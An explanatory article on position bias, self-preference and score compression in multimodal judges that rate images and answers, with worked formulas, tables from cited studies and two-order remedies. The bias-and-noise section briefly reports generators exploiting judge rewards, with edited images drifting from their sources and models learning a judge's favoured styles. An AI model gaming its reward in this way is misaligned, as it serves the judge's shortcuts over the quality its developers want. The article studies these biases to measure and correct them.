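# Position, self-preference and score-scale biases in multimodal model judges

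## What is a multimodal judge, and how does its verdict become a reward?

A multimodal judge is a model that takes in pictures and text and rates or compares the outputs of other models. Each output it judges is called a candidate, which can be an image generated from a text prompt, an edited photograph, a caption, or an answer to a question about a picture. The judge is usually a general-purpose vision-language model, such as GPT, Gemini or Qwen-VL, that follows written instructions, though some teams train a dedicated judge on human preferences. Developers use judges because human raters are slow and expensive, and because older automatic metrics, which match exact wording or measure a distance between numerical representations, miss much of what makes a caption or a picture good.

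Judges began as a tool for benchmarks and leaderboards. Developers now also use their verdicts to choose which of several outputs to keep, to label training data, and as the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model produces samples and shifts towards those that score well. A mistaken reward is more serious than a misplaced model on a leaderboard because it can change what a model learns to produce.

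### Three ways to ask

Suppose a text-to-image model has produced several pictures for the prompt "a tall horse next to a red car". The three requests below reword those of Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *One Worse Image Flips the Winner*, a study of how the manner of asking changes a judge's choice among images. In the pointwise format, the judge sees one candidate per message:

> This picture comes from the prompt "a tall horse next to a red car". [picture] How good is it from 1 to 10, counting both its quality and its fit to the prompt? Reply with a number.

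In the pairwise format it sees two:

> These two pictures come from the prompt "a tall horse next to a red car". Picture 1: [picture]. Picture 2: [picture]. Which one fits the prompt better and looks better? Reply with 1 or 2.

In the listwise format it sees all of them at once:

> These eight pictures come from the prompt "a tall horse next to a red car". Picture 1: [picture] … Picture 8: [picture]. Which picture is best in quality and fit to the prompt? Reply with its number.

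When the candidates are answers to a question, they share one picture and the judge compares texts. The next request follows the pattern of VL-RewardBench, a benchmark for judges of this kind. The question and (shortened) answers come from an example in Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge*:

> [bar chart] Question: Who is the career touchdown leader of the Seattle Seahawks? Answer 1: Shaun Alexander with 112, since his bar is the longest. Answer 2: Shaun Alexander with 112; Steve Largent is second with 101. Compare the answers on accuracy, completeness, clarity and relevance. Give your reasons, then name the better answer.

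Both answers are right. Chen and colleagues tried two judges on this pair. Gemini rated it a tie, and GPT-4V chose the second answer for its extra detail.

The formats differ in how many requests they need and in what the judge can use. In a pointwise request, the judge sees only one candidate, so the others cannot influence its score, but the judge has nothing to compare it with. For a group of eight pictures, pointwise rating takes eight requests, listwise rating takes one, and comparing every pair once takes 28.

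In 2024, Chen and colleagues tested multimodal judges in all three formats, which they called scoring evaluation, pair comparison and batch ranking. Their batch ranking requires a complete order from best to worst, whereas the listwise request above requires only a winner. They gathered 4,414 pairs of an image and an instruction from 14 datasets, including captions, mathematics, charts and text in photographs. Six models wrote about 17,000 responses, which the researchers divided among the three formats without overlap. Six of the researchers labelled responses by hand, and the team compared these labels with the verdicts of eleven judges. For scores from 1 to 5, they computed the correlation with human ratings, and for pairs, the share of matching choices, with and without ties. For rankings, they used an edit distance, which measures how much the judge's order must change to match the human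 one.

The judges came closest to human judgments in pair comparison and did worse at scoring and ranking. The individual models' scores don't describe current judges, because newer models have replaced GPT-4V, the first Gemini models and LLaVA several times over. But researchers still use the design. In *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) define the task by the same three kinds of verdict and test on the 2024 benchmark.

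### From an answer to a number

A readout is the rule that turns the judge's response into a winner or a reward. The simplest readout uses the written answer as the score, so if the judge writes "4", the score is 4. This loses information, because many pictures of unequal quality will get the same 4 on a five-point scale, and the readout cannot rank them. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) describes the same problem with yes-or-no verdicts from text judges, where the written word keeps a single bit of the underlying probabilities and leaves many ties.

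Those probabilities exist because a language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and before each token it computes a probability for every token it could write next. At the place where the score belongs, one can therefore look up how much probability the model gives to "1", "2", "3" and so on. The expected score is the average of the possible ratings, each weighted by its probability:

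s = Σ r · p(r)

Suppose the judge, rating picture A, gives probability 0.10 to a 3, 0.70 to a 4 and 0.20 to a 5. The expected score is 0.3 + 2.8 + 1.0 = 4.1. For picture B the probabilities are 0.35, 0.60 and 0.05, and the expected score is 1.05 + 2.4 + 0.25 = 3.7. The most likely written answer is "4" for both pictures, so only the expected score separates them.

Comparisons work in much the same way, with labels in place of ratings. If the judge gives probability 0.60 to the label "1" and 0.30 to "2", with the remainder on irrelevant tokens, the first picture's score is 0.60 divided by the sum of the two, 0.90, or about 0.67. *ReGround* (2026) uses this formula to rank passages and captions by relevance. Many researchers instead use the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second, which in this example is log(0.60/0.30), or about 0.69. A positive value means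 the judge favours the first picture, a negative value means it favours the second, and the magnitude shows how strongly.

The choice of readout can greatly affect how often a judge agrees with people. *Uniworld-V2* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used a multimodal judge to train image editors and checked several readouts against human choices between two edits. Written scores from 0 to 5 agreed with people 60.8% of the time, and expected scores agreed 74.7% of the time. When the judge reasoned in writing before scoring, the expected score's agreement fell to 63.4%, presumably because the reasoning settles on one number before the score appears and leaves little probability for the others.

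The relevant probabilities are those at the token where the judge gives its verdict. A judge that reasons first may write other digits before that token ("Step 2"), so *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) describes searching for the word "Score" and taking the first rating digit after it. Chang and colleagues avoid this search in most of their requests by supplying the opening words of the answer, so that the next token is the verdict. They also discard any response in which the permitted labels together have less than half of the probability. Some commercial services return probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, and others return none.

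In that case, one can ask the judge the same question many times and average the written scores. *One Prompt To Rule Them All* (2024), which studies judging summaries of opinions, averages about 100 samples. The result should be nearly the same as the expected score computed from token probabilities, since those probabilities approximate how often each answer would appear over repeated identical queries, as *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) points out. An expected score therefore already averages over the variation in the judge's answers, but it does not correct errors in the probabilities themselves.

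### What people do with the number

The simplest use of a judge is best-of-N selection, in which a model generates N candidates, the judge evaluates them, and only the winner is kept. This doesn't change any model, so a bad verdict affects only one output. The same judge can be used for both selection and training, as *EditScore* (2025) reports for a family of models that judge image edits.

A second use is to label preference pairs. The judge compares two outputs for the same prompt, and the developer stores one as the winner and the other as the loser. To turn a pile of such pairs into numbers, most methods lean on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that two statisticians proposed in 1952 for paired comparisons:

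P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Each candidate has a hidden reward r, and the chance that A beats B depends only on A's reward minus B's. A has an even chance of winning if the rewards are equal, about a 73% chance if its reward is one point higher, and about 88% if it is two points higher. Training a reward model means adjusting the r values to make the recorded winners as probable as possible. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the generator directly on the pairs. In *Listener-Rewarded Thinking in VLMs for Image Preferences*, Gambashidze, Li and colleagues (2025) list several image and video generators tuned this way. They add that the original DPO work on diffusion models, the usual kind of image generator, reported even better results when a reward model ranked the images.

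The Bradley-Terry formula resembles the readout for two labels, but it also assumes that each candidate has a single score that stays the same whichever candidate it is compared with. Under that assumption, A can beat B, B beat C, and C beat A only by chance. A judge's pairwise answers may form such cycles consistently.

The third use puts the judge inside the training loop. The model in training produces a group of samples for one prompt, called rollouts, and the judge's verdicts supply their rewards. The number may itself be a composite: for image editing, *R²LR* (2026) averages the predicted ratings of four aspects of each edit. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method for this setting, then converts each reward into an advantage:

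A_i = (r_i − μ) / (σ + ε)

Here r_i is the reward of rollout i, μ is the mean reward of its group, σ is the group's standard deviation, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A rollout has a positive advantage only if its reward is above the group mean. For example, four rollouts with rewards 3.7, 4.1, 4.1 and 4.5 have a mean of 4.1 and a standard deviation of about 0.28, so their advantages are roughly −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4. Training makes pictures like the fourth more likely and pictures like the first less likely. Dividing by σ gives every group about the same spread, so a trivial gap in scores can affect training as much as a serious one.

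Researchers disagree about whether a general-purpose judge is good enough for this role. Li and colleagues improved image editors using an off-the-shelf judge, but *Trust Your Critic* (2026) argues that such models frequently fail to give reliable rewards for image generation and editing.

### Bias and noise

A judge's score can differ from a candidate's true quality because of bias and noise, which we can write as score = quality + bias + noise. Noise changes each time the judge rates the candidate and doesn't favor higher or lower scores. If a single rating typically varies by 0.6 points, the average of nine independent ratings varies by only 0.2. Bias depends on something other than quality and recurs in every rating. If the judge adds 0.3 points for the first picture in the message, the average of nine ratings still includes the full 0.3 points.

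Huang, Song and Chen (2026), in *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?*, turn this distinction into a test. They change something that doesn't affect the quality of an edited image, such as the order of two candidates or a claim about what other raters prefer, and see whether the verdict changes. Because judges sometimes change their verdicts even when nothing has changed, the researchers also give each judge 200 unaltered samples a second time to measure this retest noise, then check whether the cue has a larger effect. Low retest noise doesn't show that a judge is good, since a judge that always picks the first image is perfectly consistent.

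Noise in the reward slows learning but, over many rollouts, favours no particular kind of output, whereas bias can reward the model for the wrong thing. Huang and colleagues, citing earlier work on reward models, warn that optimisation can amplify any shortcuts a judge leaves open. Li and colleagues saw something similar when they trained an image editor against a 3-billion-parameter judge. The reward was prone to exploitation, and the edited images drifted away from the source images. A 7-billion-parameter judge reduced the problem.

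However, there are some biases a generator cannot learn to exploit. Chang and colleagues tested a reward in which the judge sees each pair of rollouts once, always with the earlier-sampled picture first. Because the judge favoured the first picture, the earliest rollout in a group received an average reward of 0.625 and the latest 0.376, whereas an impartial judge would average 0.5 at every position. The generator cannot control which of its samples comes first, so it cannot learn to collect this bonus, which only obscures some of the reward's information about the pictures. But if a judge prefers a certain style of lighting or turn of phrase, a model can learn to produce it. A bonus that every rollout in the group receives equally has no effect on the GRPO advantage, because the formula subtracts the group mean.

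Three systematic errors matter most in what follows. Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour a candidate because of where it appears in the prompt. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs higher than their quality warrants. It becomes family preference when it extends to related models, such as those built on the same underlying network or trained on the same data. Score compression is the crowding of ratings into a narrow part of the scale, so that good and bad candidates get similar scores. Retest noise is not a systematic error, but compression makes it more harmful. If only 0.2 points separate a good picture from a poor one, a change of 0.2 between repeat ratings is enough to erase the difference.

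Chen and colleagues had already found self-preference, score-scale and position biases in 2024. GPT-4V slightly favoured its own answers. Gemini tended to give scores around 4 out of 5 and rarely gave a 1 or a 2. When the request for a ranking contained a sample order such as "ABCD", LLaVA returned that order in 88.2% of its responses, although adding more examples to the request reduced the effect. The researchers also asked GPT-4V and Gemini the same questions six times, and GPT-4V's answers were most consistent in pair comparison and least consistent in ranking.

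## How much does the order of the candidates change the verdict?

Multimodal judges often change their verdict when the two candidates swap places, even though the order has nothing to do with quality. How often this happens varies widely between judges. In one test on edited photographs, a swap reversed an estimated 2% of one judge's verdicts and 61% of another's.

### Three measures and a baseline

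The flip rate is the share of pairs in which swapping the two candidates changes which one wins. The slot-preference rate is the share of verdicts that go to a given position, usually the first. It is 50% for an impartial judge that sees every pair in both orders. The accuracy gap, which requires human labels, is how often the judge picks the human-preferred candidate when that candidate comes first, minus how often it does so when that candidate comes second.

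Suppose a judge sees 100 pairs of pictures in both orders and never declares a tie. It picks the better picture both times in 45 pairs, the worse picture both times in 13, and whichever picture comes first in 42, so its flip rate is 42%. The judge is right in 45 + 42 = 87 pairs when the better picture comes first and in 45 when it comes second, so the accuracy gap is 42 percentage points. It picks the first picture in 142 of its 200 verdicts, so its slot-preference rate is 71%.

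A second judge picks the better picture in both orders in 40 pairs, the worse picture in both orders in 8, whichever picture comes first in 47, and whichever comes second in 5. Like the first judge, it is right in 87 pairs when the better picture comes first and in 45 when it comes second, and 71% of its verdicts go to the first place. But its flip rate is 52%. The accuracy gap equals the flips towards the first place minus the flips towards the second, so it can never exceed the flip rate. It is zero for any judge that flips equally often in both directions, however high its flip rate.

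Random variation in a judge's answers also produces flips, so the flip rate needs a baseline. Suppose a judge picks candidate A with probability p each time, regardless of A's position. Two of its verdicts then differ with probability 2p(1 − p), whether the order is repeated or reversed. This is 18% for p = 0.9 and 50% for a coin toss. The expected flip rate for a judge that ignores order is therefore its retest noise, the rate at which its verdict changes when the identical question is repeated. Only the excess over that rate is evidence of position bias. Noise doesn't systematically create a slot preference or an accuracy gap, although either can appear by chance in a small sample.

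Huang and colleagues point to recent studies of text judges in which high consistency on repeated questions coexisted with substantial position bias.

Researchers use "position bias" for several of these quantities. *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), a study of graphic design, defines its "position-bias rate" as the share of pairs whose verdict is unchanged after a swap, meaning that the judge picks the same letter and therefore a different picture. This is the flip rate, so a higher value means more bias. Chang and colleagues report accuracy gaps. Huang and colleagues, whose judges may declare ties, distinguish a reversal, in which the other candidate wins, from any change in the verdict. A flip rate of 40% in one paper and an accuracy gap of 40 points in another need not describe equally biased judges.

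### Edited photographs

Before 2026, few researchers had measured how candidate order affects judges of image edits. According to Huang and colleagues, the paper on EditReward, a reward model for edits, reported the effect for one judge in an appendix, and the benchmark GEditBench v2 shuffled the order without measuring its effect.

EditJudgeBias, a benchmark published in October 2026, tests judges with thirteen irrelevant cues, including the order of two candidates, a watermark and a small sticker. It has 1,196 samples from five public collections, each with a source photograph, an editing instruction and the edited result. Because a sticker could hide part of the edit, three multimodal models, one of which also served as a judge, and human annotators checked that cues of this kind preserved the quality of the edit. Swapping the candidates needs no such check because it changes neither the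 images nor the wording of the request.

The researchers assembled 616 pairs of edits to compare, with both edits in a pair made from the same photograph and instruction. People had a clear preference in 438 of the pairs. Each judge could answer A, B or tie. Four of the five main judges were general-purpose models, and the fifth combined GPT-4o with VIEScore, an established set of scoring instructions for generated images. The researchers set the temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, to zero wherever the service allowed it.

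| Judge | Same verdict after a swap | Opposite winner after a swap | Agreement with people, one order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 89.9% | about 2% | 88.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.6% | about 9% | 84.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 79.6% | about 19% | 87.8% |
| VIEScore on GPT-4o | 68.8% | about 27% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 35.2% | 60.9% | 49.9% |

The last column counts only pairs in which the judge named a winner. In the third column, the Qwen3.5 figure is reported and the others are estimates. A verdict can change when the order is swapped because the two orders produce opposite winners or because only one of them produces a tie. To estimate the share of reversals, we subtract the share of these single ties, calculated from details Huang and colleagues give, from the share of verdicts that changed. The same method gives 62% for Qwen3.5, close to the reported 60.9%, so the estimates are probably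 accurate to within a few points.

When a comparison was repeated unchanged, the judges reversed between 1.0% and 10.5% of their verdicts. Qwen3.5 had the highest rate, but retest noise can explain only about a sixth of its reversals after a swap. Huang and colleagues report that every judge reversed more verdicts after a swap than after a repeat, but for Gemini the difference can't be more than a few percentage points if the estimate above is right. Gemini declared a tie more often than the other judges, and most of its unstable verdicts moved between a tie and a winner.

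The 60.9% figure comes from a judge that agreed with people no more often than chance. Such a judge has little basis for preferring either edit, so their order can have a large effect on its choice. The other judges agreed with people more often and were less affected by order. But a fifth of Kimi K2.5's verdicts still changed when the edits were swapped, even though it agreed with people almost as often as Gemini did.

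Results from a sixth judge, Qwen3-VL-32B, make it less likely that Qwen3.5 is an outlier. The researchers had planned this test as a replication and used the same samples. Swapping the candidates reversed 45.5% of the judge's 578 usable verdicts, while repeating the comparison unchanged reversed only 1.2% of 590, so almost all of the effect for this judge must come from the order.

A judge whose comparisons are stable can still give unstable ratings. Of the five main judges, Gemini had the steadiest comparisons, but its scores for single edits changed the most when a cue was added.

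### Images generated from a caption

Chang and colleagues studied the same question in judges that compare generated images. They took 729 pairs from MJ-Bench, a public benchmark in which each item has a caption, two images and a label for the image annotators preferred. They ran five open-weight judges (models that anyone can download and run) on each pair in both orders. Four are general-purpose models, and the fifth, UnifiedReward-7B, is a dedicated judge.

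| Judge | Right when the preferred image is first | Right when it is second | Gap (points) | Right in a random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 86.6% | 45.1% | 41.5 | 65.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 78.6% | 57.2% | 21.4 | 67.9% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 86.4% | 43.3% | 43.1 | 64.8% |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 83.2% | 49.7% | 33.5 | 66.4% |
| UnifiedReward-7B | 68.4% | 61.0% | 7.4 | 64.7% |

All five judges favoured the first image. When the preferred image came second, three of them picked it less than half the time, which is worse than guessing. A benchmark that shuffles the order and reports only accuracy would not reveal this bias. In a random order, the judges' accuracies are within about three points of one another, but the gap between a judge's accuracy when the preferred image comes first and when it comes second ranges from 7 to 43 points.

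Retest noise is not a plausible explanation. Chang and colleagues read the verdict from the token probabilities instead of sampling an answer. When they repeated requests with eight images, none of the 128 winners changed. Running messages through Qwen3-VL-32B in batches rather than one at a time introduced small numerical differences, but these changed the sign of only about 0.3% of its two-order margins (the log-odds for one candidate, summed over both orders).

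#### Separating quality from place

We can split the log-odds from the previous section into q, the judge's preference for a candidate apart from its position, and b, the bonus for coming first. When the candidate comes first, its log-odds are q + b, and when it comes second, they are q − b. Half the sum of these two log-odds is therefore q, and half the difference is b.

The judge that gave probability 0.60 to the label "1" and 0.30 to "2" had log-odds of 0.69 for the first picture. After a swap, that picture carries the label "2". If the judge now gives 0.50 to "1" and 0.40 to "2", the log-odds for the same picture are log(0.40/0.50), or −0.22. Then q is (0.69 − 0.22)/2, about 0.24, and b is (0.69 + 0.22)/2, about 0.46. The judge slightly prefers this picture, but the effect of place is about twice as large as that preference, so the verdict flips.

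The same calculation, applied to the shares for Qwen3-VL-8B, gives a rough idea of the two forces in the MJ-Bench test:

q + b = log(0.866/0.134) = 1.87

q − b = log(0.451/0.549) = −0.20

So q is about 0.83 and b about 1.03, which means that being the image people prefer multiplies a candidate's odds of winning by about 2.3, and coming first multiplies them by about 2.8. For Qwen3-VL-32B, q is 0.80 and b is 0.51; for InternVL3.5-38B, 0.79 and 1.06; for Mistral-Small, 0.79 and 0.81; and for UnifiedReward, 0.61 and 0.16. The four general-purpose judges have nearly the same q and differ mainly in b.

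These values are only illustrative, because they treat 729 different pairs as one typical pair. Suppose a judge has b = 1.5 on every pair, with q = 3 on half of the pairs and q = 0 on the other half. It would pick the better image about 90% of the time when that image came first and 50% when it came second. Estimating q and b from these shares gives about 1.1 for each, but their true averages are both 1.5. Mixing easy and hard pairs therefore makes both effects look weaker than they are. The sketch also assumes that the bonus for first place is the same for every pair, which may not be true.

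### Graphic design

Zhu and colleagues studied the same question in posters, logos, flyers and similar work, where the better candidate is less obvious even to experts. Two separate groups of five professional designers compared the outputs of four image generators on nine criteria, such as colour harmony, visual hierarchy and whether the requested text was spelled correctly. Each criterion had 80 prompts, and the four outputs for each prompt form six pairs, which gives 4,320 pairs in all.

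Six open-weight judges received the same brief as the designers, a short explanation of the criterion, and both images, with a letter just before each image. Each judge saw every pair in both orders. The table lists the judges from fewest to most active parameters per token. "Stable pairs" are those in which the same image won both times. In the last column, a flipped pair counts as half right.

| Judge | Active parameters (billions) | Flip rate | Agreement with designers, stable pairs | Agreement with designers, all pairs |
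|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 3 | 86.8% | 65.6% | 50.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 4 | 77.5% | 63.0% | 53.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 8 | 67.9% | 61.3% | 53.9% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 14 | 55.1% | 55.0% | 52.5% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 27 | 43.9% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 33 | 46.3% | 56.7% | 53.6% |

Four of the six flipped more often than a coin toss would. Zhu and colleagues did not repeat identical requests, so their rates have no baseline for random variation. But they always took the judge's most likely answer, which removes sampling randomness, and the results of Chang and colleagues suggest that this leaves little noise in locally run models. On a hosted service, however, Qwen3.5 reversed one verdict in ten on identical repeats, even at temperature zero.

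The flip rate and the agreement on stable pairs rise together (a rank correlation of 0.94 across the six judges). Zhu and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off in which some judges fall back on the first image more often but perceive more when they do make a judgement. The correlation could also arise without any difference in perception. A judge with a large b picks the same winner in both orders only when q is even larger, so its stable pairs are the ones it finds most clear-cut, and it would score well on them. Six judges are too few to decide between the two explanations.

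### Why do judges follow the order?

A judge's flip rate varies between datasets. Qwen3-VL-32B flipped on 46.3% of the design pairs and reversed 45.5% of its verdicts on edits. Chang and colleagues used HPDv2, a dataset in which people ranked nine generated images for each prompt, and paired up the three highest-ranked images. The first-shown image won in both orders in 29% of these pairs. The studies used different requests and images, and either difference could explain the spread.

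If the sketch with q and b is even roughly right, order must matter more when the candidates are closer. A judge that always gives its more likely answer flips exactly when the absolute value of q is smaller than b. With b = 1.03, it flips on every pair that it would decide with less than about 74% confidence without position bias. Results on the close pairs from HPDv2 are consistent with this. Qwen3-VL-8B changed its choice of winner in 45% of them when the order was swapped, and in nearly all of these it chose the first image both times. Its accuracy gap on MJ-Bench, which measures how many more flips favour the first position than the second, was a little smaller at 41.5 points. Qwen3-VL-32B shows the same pattern, with a flip rate of 29% on the HPDv2 pairs and a gap of 21.4 points on MJ-Bench.

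The source of two candidates doesn't show how close a judge will find them, even when one generator drew both for the same prompt. When Qwen3-VL-8B compared images from sets of eight such samples, it chose the first image 64.7% of the time. On MJ-Bench, with each pair shown in both orders, its rate works out to about 71%. Perhaps the rate was lower within the sets of eight because some samples were plainly botched and easy to reject.

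The design data offer a more direct check, because the designers agreed more on some criteria than on others. For Qwen3-VL-4B, the three criteria with the highest flip rates (colour harmony, typographic craft and visual hierarchy, all close to 90%) are also the three on which designers agreed least. This fits the idea that order matters more when the choice is hard. Qwen3-VL-32B does not show this pattern. Its highest flip rates are for the accuracy of colours (65.8%) and of the spatial layout (65.2%), on which designers agreed more than on colour harmony. Zhu and colleagues write that every judge has its highest flip rates on the abstract criteria, but their figures contradict this for Qwen3-VL-32B and Gemma. Flip rates presumably depend on how different the candidates look to the judge, which need not match how different they look to people.

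One possible cause of the position bonus is causal attention. In most vision-language models, each token can draw only on the tokens before it. The representation of the second image can therefore depend on the first image, but not the other way round, so the model doesn't treat the two equally.

Chang and colleagues tested this, though with three images per message. They blocked attention between the images, so that the model encoded each one without access to the others. In ordinary three-image requests, both Qwen3-VL judges favoured the last image. The 8B model chose it in 45% of cases and the 32B model in 46%, against 33% by chance. With attention blocked, they chose it 82% and 92% of the time, so the bias doesn't require one image to influence another. However, the models were never trained with such a block, and the answer still comes after all the images, so the test doesn't fully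 rule out causal attention as a cause.

Much of the judges' apparent preference for the last image was a preference for the number 3. In ordinary requests the two look the same, because the last image is also labelled "Image 3". Chang and colleagues separated them by leaving the images in place and reversing the numbers. The last image then won only 19% of the time for Qwen3-VL-8B and 24% for Qwen3-VL-32B, while the first image, now labelled 3, won 66% and 64%. When the judges instead had to answer yes or no about each image, without comparing numbers, the preference for the last place disappeared.

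This leaves open why the same judges lean towards the first image when there are only two. The label probably doesn't fully explain that preference, since the first position also did well in the design study, which used letters. Chang and colleagues cite earlier work in which multimodal models favoured the first image and other work in which they favoured late ones. Anyone who wants to correct for position bias should therefore measure its direction with the same wording, labels and number of images that the judge will see in use.

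### Are larger judges less affected?

The sources disagree on whether larger judges are less affected by order. Zhu and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL's flip rate fell with size, from 77.5% at 4 billion parameters to 67.9% at 8 billion and 46.3% at 32 billion. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) gives judges written criteria before they compare candidates. Without these criteria, its judges had a "forward–reverse preference gap" of 30.2 to 34.6, which the paper describes as consistent across model scales. In the MJ-Bench test, InternVL3.5-38B had a slightly larger accuracy gap than Qwen3-VL-8B, a model about a fifth of its size.

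There is good evidence that larger models in the Qwen3-VL family are less affected by candidate order. Chang and colleagues, working independently of Zhu and colleagues and with different images and requests, also found a smaller effect in the larger model. Its gap on MJ-Bench was 21.4 points, against 41.5 for the smaller model, and order affected 29% of its close HPDv2 pairs, against 45%. In the design study's table, the trend also holds across model families, except that Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-VL-32B are out of order by less than three points.

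The trend doesn't hold outside that study. On MJ-Bench, UnifiedReward-7B, the smallest of the five judges, had by far the smallest gap, and the largest judge had the largest. UnifiedReward is a trained judge, not a general-purpose model, so its training may have reduced the effect, although one model isn't enough to establish that. InternVL's results are harder to explain. Its 14-billion-parameter version fits the trend on graphic design, but the 38-billion version doesn't fit it on MJ-Bench. One possible reason is that Chang and colleagues' style of request suits the larger version badly, since it often failed to begin its answer with a number when they showed it several images at once. Newer models aren't always more consistent either. On the same pairs of edits, Qwen3.5-Plus reversed 60.9% of its verdicts, compared with 45.5% for the older Qwen3-VL-32B.

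The claim in *Auto-Rubric as Reward* is weaker than it sounds. The judges it compares on human preferences are Qwen3-VL-8B, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which come from three developers and differ in much besides size. Size could still help within each family even though the gap is similar across these three models. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* also argues that a lack of capacity can't be the main problem, because explicit criteria reduced the gap. But criteria could help by making the better candidate stand out more, which would raise q and leave b unchanged. A larger model might do the same, or might reduce b.

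The reported gap is also hard to reconcile with the results for edits. If it is an accuracy gap, it can't exceed the flip rate, so a judge with a gap above 30 points must change its winner in at least 30% of pairs. In EditJudgeBias, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash kept their verdicts in about 85% and 90% of pairs. The discrepancy could be because these models are newer, because they could declare a tie, or because the pairs were different.

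Larger judges probably show smaller order effects when other things are equal, but size is a poor guide for choosing between judges from different developers. The reduction also varies by criterion. Between the 4-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, the flip rate fell from 90.0% to 46.3% for colour harmony and from 82.5% to 39.8% for mood, but only from 73.5% to 65.8% for colour accuracy and from 73.3% to 65.2% for spatial accuracy. The rate for correct rendering of the requested text, which can also be checked against the brief, fell from 81.0% to 47.1%, so being checkable doesn't explain the smaller reductions for colour and spatial accuracy.

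The more stable judges did not judge better either. Out of every 100 design pairs, Qwen3-VL-4B gave a stable verdict on about 22, of which 14 agreed with the designers. Qwen3-VL-32B gave a stable verdict on about 54, of which 30 agreed. The larger judge gained about 31 stable verdicts, but only about 16 of them agreed with the designers, hardly more than chance would produce. Similarly, on MJ-Bench, b was half as large in the 32-billion-parameter model as in the 8-billion one, while q was practically the same.

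## Does asking in both orders solve the problem?

Asking about each pair in both orders can keep position from affecting the verdict, but the verdict can still be wrong. How much this helps depends on what one does when the two answers disagree.

### Shuffling, filtering and voting

The remedy that takes the least compute is to ask once, with the candidates in random order. Out of 100 pairs, the judge in the earlier example picks the better picture in both orders in 45, the worse picture in both orders in 13, and whichever picture comes first in 42. With a random order, it is right in the 45 and in about half of the 42, or about 66 pairs. Of its roughly 34 errors, about 21 come from the order. These errors favour no candidate on average, so position doesn't bias a leaderboard that pools many verdicts. But each verdict is as biased as before, which matters to a user who receives one picture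 chosen by a single comparison.

In a group of eight rollouts, a planned schedule can balance the order slightly better than flipping a coin for each comparison, because it can put every picture first in three or four of its seven comparisons. That would remove most of the advantage that Chang and colleagues measured for early rollouts, without extra requests.

Filtering means asking in both orders and keeping only the pairs in which the same candidate wins twice, which doubles the number of requests. With the judge above, it would keep 58 pairs, 45 of them (78%) with the right verdict, and discard 42. In the sketch with q (the judge's preference for a candidate apart from its place) and b (the bonus for coming first), a verdict flips when q is smaller than b in absolute value. The filter therefore removes the pairs that the judge rates closest rather than a random sample, and a reward model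 that uses the rest is trained mostly on clear cases.

Voting uses the same two answers but keeps every pair. A candidate that wins in both orders wins the pair, and a split vote counts as a tie. In a group, each candidate gets one point per win and half a point per tie. Pairwise ranking prompting, a method designed for ranking texts, scores candidates this way.

### What the sum cancels

A vote ignores how strongly the judge preferred its choice. The two-order margin keeps that information by adding up the judge's log-odds for one candidate over both orders. If the bonus for first place is the same in both messages, it cancels:

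m(A, B) = (q + b) + (q − b) = 2q

The picture in the earlier example had log-odds of 0.69 when shown first and −0.22 when shown second. Its votes are split, but its log-odds add up to a margin of 0.47, so it wins narrowly. Averaging the two probabilities instead always gives the same winner for a pair, although the size of the preference differs.

The bonus may differ from one pair to the next without doing any harm. A bonus of 0.3 on one pair and 2.0 on another cancels in each. What doesn't cancel is a bonus that depends on which of the two pictures stands first. Write b_A for the bonus when A comes first and b_B for the bonus when B does:

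m(A, B) = (q + b_A) + (q − b_B) = 2q + (b_A − b_B)

Suppose being shown first helps a bright picture more than a dull one. A is bright, and B is dull but slightly better, so q is −0.2, with b_A = 1.2 and b_B = 0.4. The log-odds for A are then 1.0 when it is shown first and −0.6 when it is shown second. These sum to a margin of 0.4, so A wins even though B is better. A vote would be tied, because each picture wins when it is shown first.

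Asking in both orders can't distinguish a leftover bonus for bright pictures from a real preference for them, because it yields two numbers and there are three unknowns. Chang and colleagues state in their proofs that the sum cancels a bias only if the bias is additive and equal in both messages. Their guarantee that reordering leaves the winner unchanged, except in exact ties, doesn't depend on this condition, because the margin uses both orders whatever form the bias takes.

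### Votes or margins?

Voting and margins often give different results when the candidates are close. Qwen3-VL-8B gives conflicting answers in the two orders on 45% of the close HPDv2 pairs. Voting turns all of these into ties, whereas the margin still ranks them. That is an advantage only if margins lead to better choices, since the sign of a small margin could be arbitrary.

Chang and colleagues tested this by having Qwen3-VL-8B pick the best image from a group, using different readouts of its pairwise answers. On 256 groups of eight images, they measured quality with HPSv2.1, a separate model trained to predict human preferences. They also used human ratings from a public benchmark with nine images per prompt. In the last two columns, 0% means no better than a random pick and 100% means always picking the best image. The third column comes from another 128 groups.

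| Readout | Requests for eight images | Pick changes when the images are reshuffled | Share of possible gain, HPSv2.1 | Share of possible gain, human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One order | 28 | 48.4% | 47.7% | 30.7% |
| Votes from both orders | 56 | 15.6% | 56.1% | 35.1% |
| Margins from both orders | 56 | 0% | 64.2% | 38.0% |

Voting still depends partly on order because of ties. Two or more images shared the top score in 23.4% of the 128 groups, and the published rule then selects the one that came first in the initial order.

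The margin method, Swap-Pair, also uses a rule from tournament theory to choose among the pair winners, so the last row doesn't isolate the effect of the margins. But without that rule, picking the image with the most wins by margin still recovers 62.7% of the possible gain on HPSv2.1, so most of the lead over voting must come from the margins and from having fewer ties to break.

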